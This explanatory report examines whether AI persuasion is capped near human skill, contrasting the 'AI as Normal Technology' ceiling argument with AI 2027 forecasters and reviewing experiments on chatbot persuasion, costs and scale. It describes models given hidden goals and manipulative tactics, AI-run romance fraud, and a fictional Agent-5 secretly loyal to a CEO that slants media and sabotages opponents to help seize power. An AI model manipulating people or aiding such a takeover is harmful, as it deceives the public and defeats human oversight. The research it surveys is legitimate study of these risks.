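# AI persuasion through scale, repetition, relationships and control of information

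## The claim that human persuaders are near a limit, and the forecasters' reply

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, at present mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. In a typical experiment, a person states an opinion, talks with a chatbot for a few minutes and states the opinion again, and the researchers compare the shift with the one a human persuader produces. An AI system might also gain influence without being more persuasive than a human in such an experiment, for instance by talking to millions of people at once or by determining what they read. Writers on AI disagree about how much that possibility matters.

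Influence is the broadest term in this debate. One party influences another by causing a change in that person's beliefs, feelings or actions, by any route. Persuasion is influence through communication addressed to the person, who can tell that someone is making a case and can weigh it. Manipulation gets around the person's judgement by lying, playing on fear or loneliness, or hiding the attempt to influence them. The two can overlap, and a canvasser who recites only true facts, chosen to frighten, is probably doing both. Some influence involves no persuasion. An editor who decides which stories reach a reader can change that reader's mind without making any argument to them, so a limit on how persuasive anyone can be is not automatically a limit on influence.

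The disagreement took its present form in April 2025, when two groups published long accounts of how they expect AI to develop. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in charge throughout. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and soon afterwards surpass the best humans at every cognitive task that matters.

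### The ceiling prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games mislead people about superintelligence. Computers easily beat humans at chess because the speed of human calculation limits human play, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks resemble chess. They think many others have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the events themselves are partly random, and that humans already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially humans who work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This report refers to their reasoning as the ceiling argument.

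The word "meaningfully" leaves room for a small AI lead, and the self-interest condition excludes most of what experimenters measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a study called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of its subjects only reported whether they believed a claim after talking with a model. Others faced a small cost, such as giup a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests do not necessarily show whether a model could talk someone into a dangerous act. They also admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, and the weakness they name for persuasion is limited patience. That may concede more than they intend, because patience is a large part of what separates one good conversation from a year of them.

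The prediction supports the essay's case that people can keep control of advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, and want to stop it from turning into power through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and similar measures in the organisations that use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that control becomes much easier if AI never far exceeds humans who have AI help, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". They presumably single out persuasion because many of these safeguards leave the final decision to a person, and a system that could reliably talk that person into saying yes would gain power that nobody meant to give it.

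A later study challenges the prediction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted stated political opinions further than elite competitive debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This is strong evidence against the idea that trained humans are near the limit of how persuasive a text conversation can be. It does not refute the prediction as worded, since agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice and giving to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interest.

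Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that AI can harm public opinion. Their list of large-scale risks includes the erosion of social trust, the pollution of the information ecosystem and democratic backsliding, and they say these risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They count social media recommendation algorithms as a kind of AI, and they observe that regulators have been slow to act on them, partly because the harms are hard to trace to a cause. In their account, these harms come from people and companies who use AI to pursue their own interests. They would therefore partly accept a critic's point about feeds and mass messaging. The remaining dispute is whether such influence could become catastrophic, and whether an AI system could exert it for ends that its owner never chose.

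### The published rebuttal

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who works with the forecasters, answered the essay later in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He discusses persuasion while disputing the essay's claim that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible. Alexander grants that some error is irreducible, but he sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, and he denies that a human level exists. He argues that talent has a long tail. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

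Even if the distribution of ability stays the same, the best member of a larger population is usually better, so the record depends on how many people have tried as well as on what is possible. Better tools and methods raise it further. Alexander uses forecasting as an example. An observer would have put the ceiling at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (amateurs with exceptional track records) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. He then covers persuasion in three sentences, in which he suggests that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

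This is a good reply to anyone who assumes the best persuader so far is the best possible one, but it gives much less evidence about how far off the limit is. A commenter on the post who sided with Alexander overall noted that athletes keep improving by smaller and smaller margins, and that such a series can converge near the present record. If persuasion behaves like that, AI could pass every human and still not "meaningfully" outperform them. Alexander concedes in a footnote that the limits to forecasting could lie anywhere, including exactly where humans are now, and objects only that Narayanan and Kapoor have offered little evidence.

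He also argues that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to expect humans to be as good at forecasting as possible. This argument applies poorly to persuasion. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that the ability to persuade others has long affected reproductive success, so the human mind may be heavily optimised for persuasion in a way it never was for mathematics. The commenter then becomes less sure, because language models already seem fairly persuasive.

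Alexander's passage on persuasion does not mention scale or relationships, which come up only in asides elsewhere. He remarks that AI laboratories could use superintelligence for "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". Towards the end he supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI never exceeds the brightest humans, and points out that people would still face "Einstein, Mozart, and Machiavelli all rolled into one", running many times faster than humans and available in any quantity. The mention of Machiavelli hints at a different reply, which Alexander does not develop. It would accept the limit on persuasive ability and consider the effects of having very many persuaders just below it.

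### What the two camps have said to each other

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had appeared together on a podcast, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), before either text came out. They debated again in June 2025, in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), where persuasion did come up briefly. Narayanan said that most tasks are like writing and unlike chess, and that "there's only so much that you can make a piece of text persuasive". This claim is broader than the written one because it has no self-interest condition.

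Kokotajlo first replied that an AI could be slightly better than the best humans at everything even if writing had a hard ceiling only slightly above the best human writers. His definition of superintelligence requires no more than that. Narayanan asked how such a small lead could produce dramatic change.

Part of Kokotajlo's reply was an argument about the distribution of talent, similar to one that Alexander published later. He said that if a few performers are far better than ordinary professionals, it would be a strange coincidence for the fundamental limit to be just above the best of them, but if the top performers are all about equally good, that is evidence that a limit is close. His examples were rocket-building and scientific research. He did not say how persuasive skill is distributed, so his argument does not show whether human persuaders are near a limit.

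Later, Narayanan asked again why a slight lead would matter so much. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each a little better than the best humans at everything, with a population that doubles every six months. He was thinking of productive colonies and military strength, and did not apply the idea to persuasion. Narayanan replied that people could choose not to let AI systems multiply and run unsupervised.

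Persuasion bears on whether people would make that choice freely. Late in the debate, Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies would capture the government, possibly with the help of their systems, which, if superintelligent, would be better than the best lobbyists at both lobbying and persuasion. Narayanan expected public opposition to defeat any such attempt. He also predicted that the quickest disruptions from AI would have little to do with economic efficiency, and gave people's social relationships with AI companions as one example. Neither he nor Kokotajlo discussed how those companions might affect who could influence whom.

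The two sides later listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and others from the forecasters' side. None of the points concerns persuasion, and the article never uses the word. The closest is the seventh, which says that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. That rule covers decisions people hand over to AI, but not decisions they make themselves after an AI has shaped their view.

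In the article, both sides agree that "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. That definition includes an unlimited supply of persuasion at the level of the best humans, so the agreement bears on the claimed ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor can make this concession because they do not expect such systems so soon and think building one would require long feedback from the real world.

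### An older source for the reply

The fuller version of the reply predates the whole exchange. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, listed technologies that could shift people's beliefs well before AI matched humans in general ability. He wrote when GPT-3 was the newest language model, and he labelled the essay speculation. Four of the tools matter here:

- Analyzers are improved versions of the focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests (trials of two versions of a message to see which does better) that campaigns and advertisers already use to craft and aim what they send.
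- Feeders are the recommendation algorithms and search engines that supply people with news and answers. Kokotajlo suspected that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news.
- Chatbots could attract millions of daily users by being engaging, after which an owner could retrain them to promote a theory, a government or an ideology.
- Coaches never address the target. They read the conversation so far and advise a human persuader on what to say next.

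He added drugs that make people suggestible, and specially built inputs that would probably work only on other AI systems.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect AI persuasion tools to grow stronger. Some persuasion strategies work only after much trial and refinement on a particular kind of person. No human persuader has enough conversations to learn them, but a system with records of millions of conversations might. Software also learns faster than past propagandists, who had to rely on slow and noisy signals.

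He argued that small gains would be enough. A tool that made a group's ideas spread at a 10% higher rate, or made its requests 30% more likely to succeed, would be a big deal. The 10% gain matters because spreading compounds. If each person who takes up an idea passes it to one other on average, the number of new adopters stays level. If each passes it to 1.1 others, that number grows nearly sevenfold in twenty rounds, as long as nothing counteracts the spread.

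Kokotajlo thought that progress would be gradual and that defences would improve too. Overall he expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that society would become somewhat worse at judging what is true. Even so, he put a 5% chance on the problem mattering more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A society that reasons badly would also handle the other dangers of AI badly. He expected ideologies to use persuasion tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, and unequal access to the tools to leave fewer, stronger ideologies. He thought it possible but improbable that good argument-making software on every side would help the truth to win, since two decades of the internet had not had that effect. The essay contains no measurements and relies on historical analogy, chiefly to the printing press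 and radio. Its percentages are illustrative.

The ceiling argument threatens only part of the essay. Kokotajlo believed there was "lots of room for growth" in persuasive ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor flatly deny. If they are right, any forecast that needs far better arguments than humans can produce fails. Much of the rest survives, because a feeder doesn't argue with anyone, and a coach could bring an ordinary volunteer closer to the standard of a trained persuader. A limit on the best persuaders does not limit how many people can come near them. The LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* goes further, arguing that an AI only a little better than humans could back many human allies, starting with the heads of AI companies, and drop those who fail. The post also reports a friend's objection that power resembles an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and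 adapt to them.

The reply therefore rests on four channels, each of which could give an AI system, or its owner, more influence than any human persuader, even if a single conversation with the system is no more effective than one with a skilled human. Scale lets the system contact millions of people at the same time. Long relationships let effects build up over repeated contact, and let trust or attachment influence people in ways that arguments cannot. Targeting directs influence at the people whose decisions matter most or who are easiest to persuade. Information control shapes beliefs by selecting, ranking, summarising or leaving out what people see. The first three channels depend on what each contact achieves, so a low enough limit on persuasion would weaken them, but information control can work without a persuader.

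## What the ceiling argument limits and what it leaves open

The ceiling argument takes up only a few paragraphs of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which leaves some of its steps implicit. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Any attempt to persuade someone has a high irreducible error.
2. Trained humans, especially teams of them with simple automated tools, already perform close to the limit that this error sets.
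3. AI therefore cannot do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.
4. A major route by which AI could escape human control is therefore closed.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious and claim only that control would be much easier. The conclusion also depends on an assumption they do not state and the forecasters reject, that an AI system would have to be more persuasive than skilled humans to gain a dangerous amount of influence.

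### Whether chance limits persuasion

The idea of irreducible error comes from the study of prediction, and it fits forecasting better than persuasion. Forecasters try to match an outcome they do not affect, while persuaders try to change it. Even skilled forecasters will call only about half of a long series of fair coin tosses correctly, because nothing they could learn beforehand would help. But even if nobody can tell which of a hundred strangers will agree to a request, one appeal might win over five of them and another twenty. Randomness prevents a persuader from being sure of any one person, but it does not fix the average, which is what matters to someone with a large audience.

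A more defensible version of the claim is that most of what determines people's views is already in place before any attempt to persuade them. Upbringing, friends, income and years of reading all shape an opinion, and a conversation can only affect whatever is still open to change. But this limit depends on the kind of contact. A 30-second advert changes almost nothing about a person, while a year of daily conversation might change more. Each format may have its own ceiling, and evidence of a ceiling in one is weak evidence about the others.

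*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages on ten US political issues, written by 24 language models of very different sizes, on 25,982 people. Each tenfold increase in model size added roughly the same small amount of persuasiveness, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. That small lead seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost every time.

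Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, reports that in the published version the average AI-written message, about 200 words long, moved opinion 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for, about as much as a human-written message did. It also reports that going from a model with 300 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to one with 3 trillion would probably add less than one point. The similar effects of human and AI messages, and the small gain from a larger model, look much like a ceiling.

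*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Model size still mattered only modestly, with ten times more computation in training adding about 1.6 points to an effect of 10.6. Other changes mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main training. The researchers also had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at each turn, while a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. The small model then did at least as well as the older GPT-4o.

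Diminishing returns to model size are good evidence that developers will not get a superhuman persuader just by building larger models. But they give little reason to think persuasion itself is near its limit, because changes in format and training method raised the effect well above the level where written messages had plateaued.

### Whether trained humans are already at the limit

The main test of this claim is the 2026 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for up to ten turns, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers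 compared each group's change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues everyone would argue, received pay for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

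| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching helped by about one point, which is small enough to be chance. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9 across the first two experiments.

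In his debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo argued that a limit is probably close if all the top performers are about equally good. These results add evidence on that argument that the debate lacked. The human persuaders were about equally good, since individuals within a group typically differed by less than a point. Someone who had seen only the human results could reasonably have put the maximum at about 10 points. The AI systems went well past that, which suggests that the humans shared a limitation that AI does not have.

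That limitation was apparently speed. Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable factual claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

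The results with the slowed-down AI give Narayanan and Kapoor's argument some support. AI and very good humans tied at equal speed and length, as one would expect if persuasive skill has a limit and experts are close to it. But human slowness appears to matter in text conversation, as it does in chess, and people who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down.

However, the experiment did not test an important part of their prediction that concerns teams of humans and simple automated tools. Each human persuader typed alone. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep out AI-written text, so nobody could use even a simple tool such as a bank of prepared answers. Six debaters typing at the same time could roughly match the AI's word count. Since the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of information, prepared answers and teamwork would probably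 close part of the gap, but the study did not measure how much.

Hackenburg and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. The human persuaders and participants were strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than either a stranger or an AI. The participants had agreed to take part and to pay attention for a quarter of an hour, which is hard to arrange outside a paid survey. Platforms can also limit the reach of a very persuasive AI system by requiring users to prove who they are. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that people who volunteer to discuss an issue with a stranger probably don't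 hold strong views about it.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental results but guesses that AI is still between the median human and the median professional in persuasive skill. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include winning attention and building relationships, and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve outside the laboratory. That may be the right judgement about the broad skill, but it is less informative about how well AI persuades people who are already listening, because a persuasive system with few listeners would also have weak results in the world.

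### What counts as acting against one's own interest

Because of the self-interest condition, almost none of these results count against the prediction. Part of the case for that condition is sound, since changing an opinion in a survey is easier than changing what someone does with their money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot's advice as far more convincing than the human's. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance.

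The chatbot was instructed to advise, however, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the humans' £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. The experiment shows that how convinced people feel is a poor measure of how much they were influenced, but it does not show how much the chatbot would have changed their decisions if it had been trying to persuade them.

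In the fourth experiment of the expert-persuader study, an AI tried to persuade participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the comparison group, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Linch objects that such small sums may not predict larger donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected a £20 donation as a test, so they would be unlikely to accept one of £1 or less.

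*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, came closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for. It reports nine studies of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in some conversations, instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, they asked participants to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money. Talking to the model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour more than reading information cards did, though the results varied by subject and country.

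The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI persuades better than people do. The researchers also explain that they used minor, apparent harms that might indicate larger ones because inducing real harm would be indefensible. Any ethical experiment faces the same problem, so the prediction as worded is nearly impossible to test in a laboratory, and most of the direct evidence will have to come from fraud and other crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to low-stakes tests is sound, but the lack of better ones does not show that AI couldn't talk someone into a dangerous act.

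The condition is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a person's interest as they see it or to what is actually good for them. On the first reading, the prediction is probably true of AI and of every human persuader, since hardly anyone can be talked into something they believe will harm them with no compensating reason to do it. But it rules out very little, because a persuader can change what people think is in their interest. Victims of investment fraud, for example, hand over their savings because they expect a profit. On the second reading, the persuader needs only to create a mistaken belief, so experiments on belief become relevant after all.

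In romance-baiting fraud, for example, criminals spend weeks or months building a relationship online and then steer the victim towards a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in simulations of these conversations. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the humans. They were research participants and not real victims, so their compliance is at best a stand-in for losing money. Still, the study is more relevant to the prediction than a survey on tax policy because it compares how well humans and AI build the trust that this fraud depends on.

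People also lose almost nothing personally by making many important decisions. A voter who switches parties suffers no noticeable loss, and neither does an official who approves a safety report without reading it closely. If the decision turns out badly, most of the harm falls on other people. An experiment in which people lose little by being persuaded is therefore a fair test for such decisions. These decisions are dangerous because many people make them, or because the few who do are important.

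### Adding up influence across people

A simple formula separates what the ceiling argument limits from what it does not. Aggregate influence is the sum, over everyone a persuader might affect, of the lasting change in each person multiplied by the weight of that person's decision:

A = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here c is the lasting change in a person's belief or behaviour, w is how much their decision matters, and n is the number of people. Anyone the persuader never affects adds zero. If the persuader contacts each person once and every decision matters equally, the formula becomes

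A = w × R × e × p

where R is reach, meaning the number of people who are actually contacted and pay attention. The per-contact effect, e, is how much one message or conversation changes a person compared with no contact. Persistence, p, is the share of that change which remains after a stated time.

The ceiling argument applies only to e. It gives no reason to expect a limit on how many people an AI system can contact, how often it can contact them, or whose decisions it tries to change.

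If a human persuader talks to 1,000 people and changes the minds of 5%, that is 50 people. An AI system that reaches 10 million people and changes the minds of only 2% persuades 200,000. The human could not close this gap with greater skill, because even persuading everyone would change only 1,000 minds. The AI would match the human's total even if it were 10,000 times less effective per person than the human. If the AI's results faded as much as they did in the expert-persuader study, about 28,000 of its 200,000 changes would last, still far more than the human's original 50.

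The weights can reverse the result. If each decision by the 50 people the human persuades carried 4,000 times the weight, those 50 would matter as much as the other 200,000. This might be true of legislators in a closely divided parliament. The formula also ignores interactions between people. Someone who changes their mind may then persuade others, and opposing influence from rivals and critics may cancel part of the total.

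The example is so lopsided because of the choice of 10 million, but real persuaders do differ far more in reach than in skill. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The expert-persuader study is consistent with this, since its AI systems were only about three times as effective as randomly chosen online workers.

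Persuasiveness is the factor that varies least, which weakens the claim that a ceiling on it closes off a major route to influence. For the same reason, being more persuasive than a debater gives an AI system little power by itself. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it, and that experiments skip the first step by paying people to listen.

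### Human campaigns that use AI

Defenders of the ceiling argument can reply that the toy example makes the wrong comparison. It compares one human with a machine that has a mass audience, but human organisations have had mass audiences for a century. Political campaigns buy television time and send billions of text messages in each American election cycle. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have the help of AI, because people incorporate tools into their own abilities. On that view, the fair comparison is between an AI system acting alone and a human campaign using equally good AI. The campaign can contact just as many people, and it also has money, legal standing and staff who can knock on doors, so it is hard to see what the lone AI could do that the campaign could not.

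Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. In two experiments with 10,417 participants, they found no consistent advantage for chatbots over videos of human advocates, including real campaign adverts. They estimated that, outside the laboratory, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary online adverts, which are much easier to show to large numbers of people.

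Their assumptions favoured the chatbots: a chatbot would work as well in the world as in the experiment, but an advert would have only 1% of its experimental effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median was 14%, which by the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per voter for adverts. The chatbots in these experiments were older and weaker than those that beat the debaters. But even if they were three times as persuasive, they would still cost more than $7 per voter, because most of the expense is in getting people to start a conversation.

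This reply considerably weakens the idea that only AI can talk to millions of people. But making it means accepting several points that matter to the forecasters.

The ceiling argument is no longer about human skill if it relies on campaigns keeping pace with AI by letting AI write their messages. In that case the AI is doing the persuading, and the humans supply the goals and the money. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same situation in chess, where a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. The expert-persuader study suggests that humans who paste in AI text would do about as well as the AI, but pasting was banned, so the researchers never tested this. Such a tie would not show whether humans are near a limit.

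Even if the ceiling argument is right, the number of conversations can also grow without a matching number of willing people. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that language models are new because they make conversation, the normal way humans persuade each other, scalable. Broadcasting has long been cheap, but conversation used to require a human at the other end. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, romance-baiting gangs use trafficked or coerced workers who each handle dozens of conversations at once. A gang that replaced them with AI could expand without finding more people to coerce. A government that replaced its propaganda staff with AI could also expand, and would have fewer employees who might refuse or talk to the press.

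Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI systems, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Narayanan and Kapoor would regard this as an ordinary problem of concentrated power. That view is somewhat convincing as long as the AI does what its owners want.

The argument that humans using AI can counterbalance a persuasive AI is weakest in the case forecasters worry about most, in which the AI pursues goals other than its users'. A campaign that gives such a system its messages, contact lists and conversations also gives it the campaign's reach, so the AI would no longer need to match the campaign from outside. Humans who use AI are a reliable counterweight only if they control the AI they use. The ceiling argument was meant to help show that they will, so its defenders cannot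 assume that control.

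## Reaching millions of people at once

Kokotajlo argued for the importance of scale in October 2025, in an online discussion of a story set in the world of *AI 2027*. In the story, an AI system called Agent-5 is secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that built it. It helps the executive gradually take power by slanting the media it controls and quietly sabotaging opponents. One reader doubted that such slight manipulation would work if the AI were only somewhat better than humans at politics. Kokotajlo answered that matching the best humans would be enough. He wrote that a single humanoid robot might have to be vastly superhuman at fighting to defeat the US army in a land battle, but that a million robots that were "merely expert at fighting" probably could win, and that Agent-5 is "a collective of millions".

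This argument is compatible with the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. It instead depends on influence adding up across people the way fighting strength adds up across soldiers.

### Whether influence adds up like fighting strength

In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a classic model of battle in which two forces shoot at each other and every soldier can aim at any enemy. A side's strength equals its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, so an army twice as large can match one whose soldiers are four times as effective. The larger side inflicts more losses and spreads the enemy's fire among more soldiers. Every enemy it removes stops shooting, so an early lead grows.

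Influence grows only roughly in proportion to the number of people a persuader reaches, because a voter who rejects an argument does no damage to the chatbot that made it, and winning a voter over does not stop the other side from campaigning. That growth ends when there is nobody new to contact. A million expert persuaders would achieve about a million times as much as one, without the extra advantage that a million robots have.

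Persuaders have two advantages that soldiers lack. The people they persuade can go on to persuade others. An election also gives the decision to whichever side is ahead, even slightly, so a persuader has to sway only enough people to tip the result.

The analogy is weakest where a takeover depends on particular people. A commander can order soldiers to seize a building, but a campaign that shifts average opinion by one point does not control whose opinion changes. Another commenter complained that much research covers nudging large categories of people, but nobody has explained how an AI would get from there to making a specific person do a specific thing. Mass persuasion might put friendlier people into important elected posts, but that can take years, and it doesn't work for posts that voters don't fill. The reader who began the exchange guessed, with little confidence, that subtle manipulation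 by a moderately superhuman AI could multiply the executive's chance of becoming a dictator by ten at most, and thought the starting chance was small.

### The price of a conversation

The simplest advantage of scale is that each extra conversation costs a chatbot's operator almost nothing. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to persuade a voter. They paid about five cents for the computing in each conversation and tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

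| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta adverts inviting people to chat with an AI | $3.68 | $74 |
| Similar adverts offering a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |

Computing made up just over 1% of the cost in the first row, so making the chatbot free to run would have lowered the estimate only from $74 to $73. Cheap AI text therefore does little to help a persuader who has no audience.

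"Persuaded voter" is also a generous term, because the estimate concerns support for a policy and nobody observed a vote. Chen and colleagues assumed that conversations raised support by five percentage points. That is roughly the effect that remained five weeks after an experiment on college fees for undocumented immigrants, down from about 13 points immediately afterwards.

Spending more money could not have bought much more attention by these routes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the adverts with the $1 offer, 73 (fewer than one in a hundred) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade 5,500. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them on Chen and colleagues' pessimistic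 1% assumption about adverts, or about 290,000 on their median expert's estimate of 14%. Ordinary advertising can therefore probably still persuade more people, as well as being cheaper.

Newer chatbots have become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 participants. In August 2025, four leading models raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but a technical fault blanked out the human video, so the researchers adapted the second figure from their earlier study. In November, they tested newer models without a human comparison, and the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for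 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This overturns the 2025 finding that chatbots and adverts are about equally persuasive once people are paying attention. It does not change the cost of getting that attention, since the participants were again paid volunteers. The researchers also measured opinions only straight after the conversation. If the effect were 50% larger and lasted as long, the cost of $74 would fall to about $49, but the response rate to the adverts would still be under 1%.

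### Learning from many conversations

A canvasser who talks to thousands of people over a career relies mostly on memory to learn what works, and cannot easily teach it to others. Software can record every conversation, compare how well different approaches worked and use the results to update every copy at once.

The best evidence on how much this helps comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the UK study that compared models of different sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues ran it from December 2024 to May 2025, using 707 British political positions balanced between left and right. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

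In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked with AI models for seven turns on average, or about nine minutes, although they needed only two turns to be paid. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained.

The model that picked the best of another model's draft replies had been trained on 56,283 of these conversations. For chatbots with openly available weights, its choices added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3, an improvement of almost a third. For the leading commercial models, they added only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no measurable difference.

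Tens of thousands of conversations were enough to turn a weak persuader into a fairly strong one, but they did little for a strong one. This would be expected if the strong persuader were near a ceiling, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts may instead have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The picking model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so a system with more freedom to vary its approach might gain more.

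The researchers compared eight instructions to the model, and the most effective told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. That instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. When Chen, Kalla and Le gave the same instruction to newer models, it made no difference on average. It helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 was far less persuasive with it, at 11.0 points instead of 20.4. So what an operator learns from one model's conversations may be wrong for its successor, and the operator would have to keep running experiments to keep the advantage.

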